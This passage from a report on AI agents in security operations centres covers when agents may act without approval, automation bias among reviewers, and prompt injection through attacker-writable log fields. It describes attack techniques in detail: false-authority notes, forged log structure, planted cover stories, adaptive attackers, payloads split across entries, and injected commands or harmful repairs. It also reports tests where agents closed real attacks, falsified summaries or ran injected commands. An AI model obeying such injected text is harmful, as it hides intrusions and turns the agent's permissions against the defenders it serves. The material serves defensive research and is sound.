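Some attacks do their damage without spreading to another machine. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes an incident in which attackers took over an account and copied data out in less than five minutes. A reviewer who took half an hour could not have prevented that theft.

According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is partly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the figure does not measure how fast attackers move through a network. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations that year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

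Other intruders stay hidden for weeks. The median time that intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to espionage and to North Korean workers who obtain IT jobs under false identities. After two weeks, a half-hour review usually adds little to the loss, so B is small and the case for approval is stronger. The type of attack should therefore affect the decision as much as the type of target. An agent might isolate a laptop at once when files on it are being encrypted, but wait for an analyst when the evidence points to espionage that began last month.

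Approval also gives someone who knows the business a chance to stop a harmful action, which the customer in AT&T's case never had. An analyst can ask a server's owner before isolating it, and the answer may change both p and C.

Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the firm Dariel, told IT-Online that requiring approval for every step tends to bring back the delay automation was meant to remove. He would let an agent isolate a single machine with little or no approval, and would narrow its authority as actions become harder to reverse or affect more systems. He suggests that an organisation's leaders decide which processes can tolerate immediate action, and accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of those actions will be wrongful. No measurement supports that figure, and in Canale's simulation the share was about 12%. A single limit for all actions would also fit the rule badly, because with the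 invented costs above, even 50% would be acceptable for laptops, while 1% might still be too high for a system whose loss would endanger patients.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

An organisation also needs a record of what it has decided, or staff will have to reconstruct the agent's authority from the settings of several products. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, proposes one in an article for SANS. His Security Autonomy Matrix is a table with one row for each security workflow in which an AI's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. It divides the AI's actions into five classes:

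- Read: querying logs, mailboxes and other data
- Write: making changes that the AI can undo, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account
- Send: communicating with people outside the security team
- Spend: committing money or other resources
- Delete: removing something that staff can restore only from a saved copy, if at all

Stopping a running process belongs under Delete, because the contents of its memory disappear. Each class then receives one of five levels of autonomy:

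1. Manual: a person does the work without AI.
2. Advisory: the AI recommends an action, and a person carries it out.
3. Supervised: the AI carries out the action after a person approves it.
4. Conditional: the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
5. Independent: the AI acts alone, and a person audits its actions later.

The greatest increase in authority comes from Supervised to Conditional, where the AI first acts without approval for each action. One agent can have different levels for different actions. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes independently but need approval for each deletion. Zeltser points out that making an action reversible can justify more autonomy. If the agent quarantines emails instead of deleting them, staff can restore a legitimate message, so the agent can handle routine removals alone.

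Each row also names the person who answers for the AI's actions and gives a date on which its authority expires. A row for the hospital might contain the following entries, all invented:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Contain suspected malware on office laptops |
| Autonomy | Read: Independent. Write: Conditional, for isolating up to three office laptops an hour. Send: Supervised. Spend: Manual. Delete: Supervised. |
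| Accountable person | Maria Keller, SOC manager |
| Gate | The analyst on duty checks each isolation within 15 minutes and can release the laptop. Any further isolation in the same hour waits for approval. |
| Residual risk | An employee may lose network access for 15 minutes. The agent cannot isolate servers or ward computers. |
| Re-evaluation trigger | Two wrongful isolations in a quarter, a change of model, or 31 March 2027 |

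The change of model matters because the agent qualified for autonomy while running the old one. If the date passes without renewal, isolation returns to Supervised and the agent needs approval to isolate each laptop.

The five classes alone cannot determine the level. Isolating a laptop and isolating a domain controller are both Write actions, and only the limits in the row distinguish them. The decision rule can help set those limits because it requires an estimate of the damage for each kind of target. The matrix only records the limits, so unless someone configures the hospital's tools to match it, the agent could still isolate a fourth laptop or a server.

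*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an agent that gained autonomy in stages during exercises in a simulated SOC. It began by filtering alerts and advising analysts. As the analysts came to trust it, they let it take more actions without approval. They also reversed blocks it was not meant to make. Restarting a service still required approval. The exercises show that analysts can supervise an agent in this way, but wrongful blocks in a simulation don't disrupt anyone's real work.

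### How well people review an agent's proposals

The decision rule assumed that reviewers are always right, but real reviewers make mistakes, partly because of their workload. In Canale's simulation of a company of only 200 people, reviewers had 76 alerts a day, which would take about 25 hours at twenty minutes each. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people were especially likely to accept automated advice without checking it when they had a heavy mental load. A SOC that sends every action for approval may therefore weaken its review of the few actions that matter.

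This is a form of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst approves isolating a healthy server. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem the system did not flag, such as an attack the agent classified as benign.

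Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners had long complained mainly about false alerts, but as they delegated more to language models, they increasingly feared that over-reliance would lead analysts to miss attacks. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as incident analysis. The interviews record opinions and experience, and do not measure how often analysts miss attacks for this reason.

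Experiments suggest that the bias is real but varies widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw advice from an AI. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the error rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

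Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the result. SOC analysts resemble the experts, but an analyst who must approve dozens of similar proposals in a shift may lose some of that advantage.

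The most relevant trial, Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), randomly assigned analysts to review reported emails with or without the company's agent. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts. This is encouraging evidence that analysts can catch the agent's false alarms, although Microsoft sells the agent. It is weaker evidence that they can catch attacks the agent misses, because analysts may scrutinise malicious verdicts closely and still accept benign ones too easily. The analysts also judged emails, where a mistake usually does less harm than wrongly isolating a server.

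Human reviewers also make mistakes without any influence from AI. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 794 security cases. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alerts. The paper cites typical ranges for experienced analysts of 85% to 90% for recognising real attacks and 70% to 80% for rejecting false alerts, which suggests that a reviewer might accept 20% to 30% of false alerts. These ranges come from general SOC data, not from analysts who judged the same cases, so they do not prove that the agent was better.

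The decision rule can take this into account. Let w be the share of wrongful actions that the reviewer approves anyway. Waiting for review then prevents only the remaining share of the cost, and the rule becomes:

p > (1 − w)C / (B + (1 − w)C)

If w is 0.3, the threshold for the domain controller falls from 0.91 to about 0.88. If the reviewer approves everything, w is 1 and the threshold is 0, because the review adds delay without preventing any wrongful isolations. A threshold of 0 would not make it safe for the agent to isolate domain controllers without approval. The organisation would need to improve the review or remove the agent's power to isolate them. The true value of w may be higher than 0.3, because the only harmless cases the reviewer sees are those that have already misled the agent, and these are likely to be the hard ones.

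A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is especially likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that researchers placed in a working SOC, where it gathered evidence from several systems and drafted a report for an analyst, who made the final decision. This saves repetitive work, but the analyst's decision starts from evidence that the agent selected. The researchers used the companion themselves first, offered it only to experienced analysts, and told them to treat its output as support, not as an authority.

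Those precautions would not reveal a search that the agent never ran. If the hospital's agent never queried the change calendar, the analyst might not be able to tell from its summary. Text an attacker has placed in the logs can also distort the summary.

Citations solve only part of this problem. In Canale's tests, neither Gemini model cited an event missing from its evidence, but on real attacks only 56% to 68% of the events they cited belonged to the attack. His small trained models cited the right events far more often, but their written summaries repeated a stock sentence from their training data, so an analyst had no reasoning to check.

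Longer explanations may not help either. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, explanations can increase over-reliance, and reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An approval screen should therefore make checking easy, for example by showing the original log events, the target's permanent identifier, the services that depend on the target and any searches that failed, with the agent's summary below them.

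People also rely less on AI when they must decide before they see its recommendation. For a domain controller, a SOC could withhold the agent's verdict until the analyst has examined the evidence and recorded their own. This would lose much of the time the agent saves, so it suits only the few actions where a mistake would be very damaging. For laptops, a second analyst could recheck a sample of approved isolations each week, which would also give the SOC its own estimate of w.

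## How attackers change an agent's verdict through logs and alerts

An intruder may have influenced the summary that an agent gives an analyst. Security logs record what outsiders type and send, and a SOC agent reads those records together with its own instructions. Through prompt injection, an attacker can place text in a log that causes the agent to close an alert about a real attack or to suspect a harmless machine.

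### Why security logs attract prompt injection

In a SOC, the defender's own software delivers the attacker's text to the agent. Agents that read web pages or documents also face prompt injection, but the attacker must first get them to open the right one. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that traffic sent to a public service is logged by design, so the attacker needs no extra step to deliver the text. A single web request can carry both an attack and a false explanation of it.

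Blocking an attack does not remove the attacker's text from the logs. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes laboratory demonstrations from the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, including one in which a blocked web request stayed in a log that an agent later reviewed. The text can also sit unread for a long time. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, call this passive prompt injection, because the text has no effect until an analyst asks a model about the stored logs.

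The attacker needs little access or knowledge. Pandey and Bhujang assume someone who can send traffic to a public website or sign-in page but has no password, cannot reach the internal network and cannot alter stored logs. This person knows that the defender uses a language model somewhere in the process, but not how its instructions are worded.

A successful injection also hides the intrusion, because it manipulates the agent that was supposed to detect the intrusion. Once the agent closes the alert, nobody has a reason to reopen the case that contains the injected text.

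### Fields that attackers can write

An outsider can write some log fields without breaking in, and an intruder who controls a machine or an account can write many more. The table combines fields from Pandey and Bhujang's list with others that Canale used in his simulated company. It also includes fields that Nakajima used in *The Dark Side of Autonomy* against an agent that investigates compromised machines.

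| Field | How the attacker writes it | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requested web address, and the browser's description of itself | Sends a request to a public website | None |
| User name in a failed sign-in | Tries to sign in under an invented name | None, if the sign-in service is public |
| Email headers | Sends an email | None |
| Domain name in a lookup | Gets a machine to look up a name the attacker chose | Malware on the machine, or an employee who opens a link |
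| Headers in a web server's reply | Runs the server and adds text to its replies | A machine or tool that contacts the server |
| File path, command line or scheduled task | Runs or schedules a program with a misleading name or options | Control of a machine |
| Reason given for emergency access, or title of a code change | Fills in the form | A stolen account, or a job at the organisation |

The defender's software fills in other fields, such as the event time and the name of the rule that raised the alert. These are much harder for an outsider to influence. A SOC agent usually receives both kinds as plain text in the same input, and unless something marks the difference, the model has to infer which parts an attacker could have written.

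Logging software can shorten or reformat fields, so a long message may not reach the agent intact. This gives limited protection, because an attacker can split the message across several log entries. Karanjai and colleagues did this so that a filter checking one entry at a time would find only harmless fragments. The model processed the entries together, and the attack succeeded in 76.4% of cases.

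### What attackers try to achieve

An attacker's most obvious aim is to suppress a detection by getting the agent to label an attack as harmless, leave it out of a summary or recommend that nobody respond.

Attackers may also want to distract defenders by directing suspicion at something harmless. Nakajima, who works in incident response at the Japanese IT company NTT DATA, got an agent to report a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task as suspicious, with invented reasons. If an agent is allowed to isolate machines, the same technique could let an outsider choose which machine it isolates. In the hospital, for example, an attacker could make failed sign-in attempts with user names written to implicate the prescription server. The agent might then isolate that server even though the attacker never got into it.

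Attackers may also try to prevent analysis. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists this "denial of analysis" alongside suppressed detections and decoy investigations. For instance, injected text might make the model return an answer that the surrounding software cannot interpret. If the software then sends the alert to an analyst, the attacker has only added to the queue, but if it treats the failed investigation as a benign result, the attack goes unnoticed.

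Besides causing a wrong verdict, injected text can make an agent use its tools on the attacker's behalf. Limiting the agent's permissions helps against this misuse, but Nakajima found that a restricted role did not stop the attacks that hid evidence or misdirected the investigation, so an agent that can only read logs and write summaries can still be wrong about what happened.

### A test of four kinds of injected text

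Pandey and Bhujang's May 2026 paper compares the main techniques under controlled conditions. The researchers used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and wrote a program to generate artificial logs. Each test had 200 logs, of which 120 recorded attacks. The program injected text into one randomly chosen field of each attack log and left the harmless logs unchanged.

They tried four classes of text:

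- A direct override tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and call the activity benign.
- A false authority claim imitates a note from the security team, for example one that says the activity is already on an approved list.
- A forged structure imitates the end of the log entry and then adds what looks like a finished verdict.
- A fake encoding is a direct override with a label that makes it resemble encoded data.

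The model had to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. An attack on a label succeeded if the model called a malicious log benign. An attack on a summary succeeded if the model accepted the injected instruction, left out the attack or concluded, contrary to the log, that the activity was harmless. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation.

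The researchers tested every combination of four classes of text and three tasks with no defence and with each of three defences, for a total of 48 conditions. The first defence put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags, dropped the filter and forced the output into a fixed set of answers.

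Direct overrides never changed a label. They did somewhat better elsewhere, with at most 15% success in summaries and 9% in recommendations. The fake encoding never worked on any task, but it was ordinary text with a misleading label, so this result does not show how the model would treat text that really is encoded. The other two classes were far more effective, as these success rates (in per cent) show:

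| Defence | False authority: labels | False authority: summaries | False authority: advice | Forged structure: labels | Forged structure: summaries | Forged structure: advice | Average, all four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 49 | 34 | 17 | 96 | 39 | 26.6 |
| Tags | 15 | 44 | 11 | 17 | 75 | 37 | 17.3 |
| Tags and filter | 22 | 35 | 21 | 22 | 27 | 8 | 13.2 |
| Tags and fixed answers | 33 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 38 | 10 | 11.8 |

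With 120 attacks in each condition, the main figures have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, so small differences, such as 15% versus 22%, may be due to chance.

The averages in the last column make the model look safer than it was, because half of the attacks they cover belong to the two classes that rarely or never worked, which an attacker would avoid. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average was about 51% with no defence and 24% with fixed answers.

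Summaries were the weakest point. Without a defence, a forged structure succeeded in 96% of them, although the researchers found no explicit benign labels in those summaries. The model usually left out the attack, softened the description or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitoring tool that searched summaries for the word "benign" would have missed almost every successful attack. In one case, the model described a web request as routine application traffic even though it contained an obvious attempt to run commands on a database.

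An analyst who relies on such a summary has no sign that anything is missing. Pandey and Bhujang recommend showing where each piece of text came from and escaping raw log content so it cannot imitate part of the interface.

### Why fixed answers did not stop false authority

Restricting the model to a few permitted answers appears to have made its labels easier to manipulate, even though attackers could no longer make it write whatever they liked. False authority claims succeeded 15% of the time with tags alone and 33% when the researchers added the restriction, a gap wider than the margin of error.

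The restriction limits which answers the model can give, but the false claim has already affected its judgement. A model that accepts a note saying the security team has approved the activity will choose "benign", which is one of the permitted answers. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having few options also makes the model more likely to label doubtful cases "benign". A model free to write a sentence might have expressed some suspicion, although the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

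Nakajima's results look more favourable to fixed formats. He connected models to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from machines, and asked them to look for suspicious scheduled tasks, which are programs that Windows starts at set times. One task contained text that imitated the end of a data record, followed by an instruction telling the model to report that it had found no threat. He tested four models with four wordings of the request and ran 50 trials of each combination.

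| Wording of the request | Gemini 2.5 flash | Gemini 2.5 flash-lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The same attack on Qwen3-235B failed every time when the analyst asked for a strict format and succeeded every time when the analyst asked for a concise evaluation. A SOC that tests an agent with one carefully written request may therefore learn little about how the agent behaves when an analyst types a short question.

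The two studies may disagree because the researchers used their injected text to request different things. Nakajima demanded a particular sentence, which the strict format had no obvious place for, while Pandey and Bhujang used false authority claims to request a label that the format allowed. If this is the reason, an attacker who guessed Nakajima's format might succeed more often by requesting a permitted value. Nakajima's strict-format request also included step-by-step instructions for the model, so the format may not account for all of the protection.

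### How far the success rates apply to other models

Pandey and Bhujang's percentages come from one older model that read artificial logs one at a time, without tools. The attackers in their test could not adapt to the model's answers. Real logs may also contain shortened or reformatted fields, which could make injection easier or harder.

Their own paper shows how quickly such numbers go out of date. The researchers built a simple program that imitated a model's responses using success rates from earlier studies. It predicted that, without a defence, direct overrides would change 92% of malicious labels to benign, but the true figure for gpt-4o-mini was 0%. A newer model could differ just as much from gpt-4o-mini, in either direction.

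Other experiments have produced very different rates:

- Karanjai and colleagues tested three production models on a collection of 12,847 log entries, including 2,569 with injected text. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average without defences.
- Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 362 successes in 2,250 runs on five open models, or 16.1%. The models summarised log entries that a search program had selected for them.
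- Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models that could run commands to fix cloud systems. The share of attacks that made a model run the injected command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B.

These studies used different attacks, tasks and definitions of success, so nobody can combine their results into one rate for SOC agents. But Shah's range suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. An organisation needs to run tests with its own model, instructions and logs, and repeat them when any of these changes.

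Defences also reduced attack success in Karanjai and colleagues' tests, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded against a combination of input filters, stronger instructions and output checks. That may still be too many when an attacker can easily try again. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 58% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.916¹⁰). Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and a failed one may draw attention to the attacker.

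### Cover stories and an attacker who adapts

The injections described so far either give the model an order or imitate a verdict. An attacker can instead plant a cover story, which is a false innocent explanation for malicious activity, such as a claim that it is a maintenance job approved by the operations team. Canale's experiments suggest that current models resist orders much better than they resist cover stories.

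He first added fixed, instruction-like text to fields in his simulated company that an attacker could write to, and ran each case with and without it. When he put the text in half of the writable fields, neither Gemini 3.1 flash-lite nor Gemini 4 closed a case because of it. When he put it in every writable field of the attack's own events, flash-lite closed one extra case but kept open three that it closed without the text. Gemini 4 closed no extra cases, and the text made it more suspicious. About 10% of verdicts changed between runs anyway, so the one extra closure may be due to chance.

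He then replaced the fixed text with an adaptive attacker, a second language model that wrote text for the attacker-controlled fields, received the triage model's verdict and tried again if the case stayed open. It had eight tries against flash-lite but four against Gemini 4, where a spending limit also reduced the number of cases.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
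| Closed without any injected text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases targeted | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one try | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four tries | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight tries | 15 (56%) | Not tested |
| Closed despite the policy gate | 8 (30%), within eight tries | 2 (8%), within four tries |

The fairest comparison between the models is at four tries, where the attacker succeeded in 37% of the remaining cases on flash-lite and 17% on Gemini 4. The more capable model was harder to deceive, but the sample is small, and the 17% represents only four cases. The attacker was also flash-lite, a small model, so a better writer might have succeeded more often.

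The triage models also made many errors without injected text. Flash-lite closed 34 of the 46 cases, including 19 that it would have closed without the injection. Gemini 4 closed 8 of 28, including 4 that it would have closed without it. A test that reports only how often injections succeed can therefore miss much of the risk that an agent will close a real attack.

The successful texts that Canale lists described such things as an approved debugging session, a routine health check or maintenance under a ticket number, and none gave the model an instruction. The policy gate stopped about half of them. The rest made the model confident enough to meet the gate's requirement.

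### Why "treat this as data" does not help

Canale had already told the models to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. That rule may help against a direct override, because the model can recognise the instruction and ignore it. A cover story contains no instruction, so the model can follow the rule and still reach the wrong conclusion because the data is false.

The model can't simply ignore such text either, because honest explanations appear in the same fields. Suppose the hospital's administrators must give a reason when they request emergency access to patient records. An intruder with a stolen account writes that the access is for moving records to a new server. A real administrator might have written the same words during the Sunday-morning move, so the model can't tell from the wording which of them wrote it.

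The agent has to compare the claim with a source that the intruder cannot edit. The change calendar might show whether staff had planned a move that night, and the work schedule might show whether this administrator was on duty. The agent needs to match the account, the system and the time, because an intruder may have read about a real maintenance job and copied its ticket number. If the calendar is unavailable, the claim remains unconfirmed, and the agent should not treat it as evidence that the activity is legitimate.

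Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model be required to cite the specific fields that support any benign verdict, and that it not advise inaction without evidence that a program can check. Software could then send an analyst any case where the only innocent explanation came from a field the attacker could write, even if the model had not detected that the explanation was false.

Collecting evidence from several places also makes a cover story less useful. Canale repeated the adaptive attack on his fuller system, which could raise several alerts about one intrusion. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert for two of them, but both had another alert whose evidence the attacker could not change. Seven attacks are too few to establish a reliable rate.

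### How much feedback a real attacker would have

Canale's attacker learned the verdict after every try, which an outsider normally would not. A real intruder might guess the verdict from whether the stolen account still works, but this is slow and unreliable because an analyst may be watching without having acted yet.

The attacker's texts led the triage model to call the case malicious in 85% of attempts against flash-lite and 81% against Gemini 4. Repeated failed attempts could therefore expose an intruder, provided that the SOC looks for them across alerts instead of judging each alert separately.

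An attacker could avoid this risk by practising on a commercial model at home. Canale tested how well texts carry over between models by trying those written for the two Gemini models on small models he had trained himself. One of these models closed 5 of 34 attacks without injected text, and 11 when the attacker could choose the most effective text from the collection. The attacker needs a way to make that choice, so this is a favourable case. The results still suggest that keeping the name of the agent's model secret offers limited protection.

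### Demonstrations on security tools

Several security researchers have shown that injected text can reach a model through ordinary logging software. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three demonstrations in which a consultant on the company's SpiderLabs research team used chatbots set up to summarise logs.

In the first demonstration, the consultant put an instruction in the part of a web request that identifies the browser. The chatbot replaced the attacker's internet address in its summary with a false one and did not mention the change. The second demonstration produced the same result with an instruction in the user name of a failed login over SSH, a common way to access servers remotely.

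The third used a failed Windows sign-in to implicate an uninvolved payroll computer. Based on documentation, the consultant expected a limit of 20 characters for the user name, but Windows recorded 120 characters in that field and another 120 in the domain field. The injected text told the chatbot to name the payroll computer as the source. The chatbot's summary did so and recommended checking that computer's address for signs of compromise.

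LevelBlue initially withheld this demonstration while it contacted the supplier, which its *Scenario 3* later identified as Microsoft. Microsoft's security response centre judged that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That judgement concerned the long name fields in Windows, which the consultant had reported, and did not address whether Microsoft's own AI products resist prompt injection.

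In all three demonstrations, the original log entries still contained the true addresses, and only the summaries were false. A program that took the target of a containment action from the original entry instead of the model's summary would not have isolated the payroll computer. An analyst who compared the two would also have seen the difference.

These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. LevelBlue reported only a few successful examples, did not name the models and did not test a commercial SOC agent.

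Nakajima describes a similar demonstration by the security company Sygnia, which put comments in a command for PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool. The command downloaded Mimikatz, a program that steals passwords, and Sygnia used the comments to tell the AI to leave obvious signs of Mimikatz out of the summary. Sygnia reported that it could manipulate summaries intended for SOC staff. Nakajima does not name the AI product or give a success rate.

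Seymour, who works at the software company Salesforce, came closer to a real deployment in a study he presented as a poster at DEF CON 34. The study lists which attacker-controlled fields survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tests whether text in each one reaches and influences the agents that read from the SIEM. This addresses the main weakness of tests on artificial logs, which don't show whether software along the way would remove or alter the injected text. The poster's published abstract gives no success rates.

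### Evidence of use by real attackers

The clearest sign that malware authors have tried prompt injection is a sample the security company Check Point described in 2025. According to Nakajima, the program contained text telling any AI system that examined it to forget its previous instructions and report finding no malware.

The sample shows intent, but it is weak evidence that the method works. Nakajima does not say whether the text ever deceived a model. The text was a direct override, the kind that failed to change any label in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment and rarely worked in Canale's. It also targeted systems that inspect a program's code, which is a different task from investigating a SOC's alerts.

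PointGuard AI describes all the reported GhostJacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests, and the LevelBlue and Nakajima attacks were also demonstrations. None of these sources documents a real intruder who escaped detection by misleading a SOC agent. As with wrongful containment, the lack of documented cases is only limited reassurance, because a successful injection leaves behind only a closed alert.

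A SOC can look for past attempts by searching its stored logs for text that addresses an AI system or claims to come from the security team, then checking how the agent handled the related alerts. This search would probably find crude overrides like the one in Check Point's sample. It would be much less likely to find a cover story, which can be indistinguishable from a genuine maintenance note until someone asks the person who supposedly approved the work.

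## How injected text turns into a privileged action

If an agent can isolate machines, disable accounts or change firewall rules, an attacker without those permissions can use injected text to make the agent do damage with them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

Suppose the hospital's agent has a firewall account with permission to block addresses. A stranger sends the hospital's public website a request containing a false note that an attack is coming from the prescription server's address. The agent reads the note in the web server's log and sends the firewall a request to block that address. The firewall confirms that the agent has permission and applies the block. Nothing in the agent's request shows that a stranger prompted it.

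The attacker did not need a password, and the firewall's records show an authorised account doing its usual work. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* points out that such attacks look like normal incident response that went wrong. It adds that the injected text can also arrive through tickets, chat messages and runbooks (written procedures for handling incidents).

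### The path from a log field to the firewall

The attack on the prescription server has five steps, and a control at any of them could stop it.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Log field | The web server records the stranger's text. | Software replaces text that outsiders can write before the model reads the log. |
| Model | The agent accepts the false note. | A filter detects the injection, or the model resists it. |
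| Tool call | The agent requests a block on the address in the note. | Software checks where the address came from and refuses the request. |
| Permission | The agent's account may block any address. | The account cannot block the hospital's own servers. |
| Execution | The firewall applies the block. | A person must approve it first. |

Controls on tool calls and permissions can work even if injected text has completely misled the model. Human approval is less independent of the model, because the approver may rely on the agent's account of the incident.

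*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run networks and cloud services. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for the safety of agents that make changes. It treats drafting a change and applying it as separate powers, so an agent can be allowed to draft changes without being able to apply them.

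### Planting a false repair

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes attacks on AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents, which look for faults in running software and propose repairs. Like some SOC agents, they read logs and can run commands, but they investigate failures instead of intrusions.

The researchers wrote a program that needs no inside knowledge of its target. It maps the public parts of a website, then sends malformed requests, because software often logs an error together with the input that caused it. On a test social network, 120 requests left the attacker's text in 29 records. The flood of errors also triggered the alert that started the agent, so the attacker could influence when the agent read the text.

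The injected text gave a plausible cause for the errors and suggested a repair that would weaken the system. One repair installed software from a source the attacker controlled, another rolled a program back to a version with known flaws, and a third weakened a security setting. The text offered the repair as a quick way for the agent to complete its task and did not order the agent to abandon that task.

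The researchers tested three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, with five trials of each combination. Across the 180 trials, the agent proposed the attacker's repair about 90% of the time. In one application, the attacker's text could enter the records only as part of a web address, which garbled it, but the attack still succeeded in 82% of trials. The attack also succeeded in 82% of trials against the more resistant agent design running GPT-4.1.

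Ordinary injections did much worse. The researchers tried ten well-known ones against the combination that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in more than half of those trials. This agrees with Canale's finding that models resist orders better than they resist false explanations.

A trial counted as a success when the agent submitted the harmful repair, even if nothing carried it out. The researchers used another language model to judge whether the repair matched the attacker's, and found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. Pasquini and colleagues first released the paper in August 2025, so both target models were already old when it reached the conference.

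Human approval might not have stopped these repairs. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to the attacker's false explanation, which had not included it. An analyst who checked the version would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest of the proposal more.

### Removing the attacker's text

The same researchers built a defence called AIOpsShield, which breaks the path before the model reads anything. It works in two stages:

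1. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends a unique marker to every input it can find in the application. It then searches the logs for the marker to learn which fields outsiders can write, and creates a template for each kind of record that contains one.
2. While the agent is running, the software replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders such as "User#12". The same text always receives the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell when a name appears twice. Human staff keep access to the original logs.

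None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield in place. But the test favoured the defence, because AIOpsShield's first stage found the fields with the same program the attack used. An attacker who found a different field could still get text to the agent. The researchers acknowledge this risk but argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read their own source code. They also warn that some logs may have too little structure for templates to work.

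Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on AI-driven SOCs, though they did not test one. Their defence would be harder to use there because it assumes that text from users adds little to the diagnosis of a software fault, but in a SOC that text is often the evidence. Replacing a requested web address with a placeholder would hide an attempt to run commands on the hospital's database, and an agent cannot judge a phishing email without its contents. The defence suits fields whose exact wording rarely matters, such as an invented user name in a failed sign-in.

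### Running commands found in logs

If injected text reaches the model, the model may refuse to act on it. LogJack, Shah's April 2026 test, measured how often models refuse when an agent has unrestricted tools. The agents were cloud debugging assistants, not SOC agents, and could request any shell command (an instruction typed directly to the operating system). The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

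The benchmark has 42 texts placed in five kinds of cloud record. Thirty-two of the texts contain an injected command and 10 are harmless controls. Each of the eight models read every text five times, giving 160 trials with attacks and 50 without per model. In the table, a dangerous command is one that Shah's software recognised as risky, such as one to change permissions or delete data.

| Model | Ran the injected command | Ran any dangerous command | Detected the injection | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
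|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

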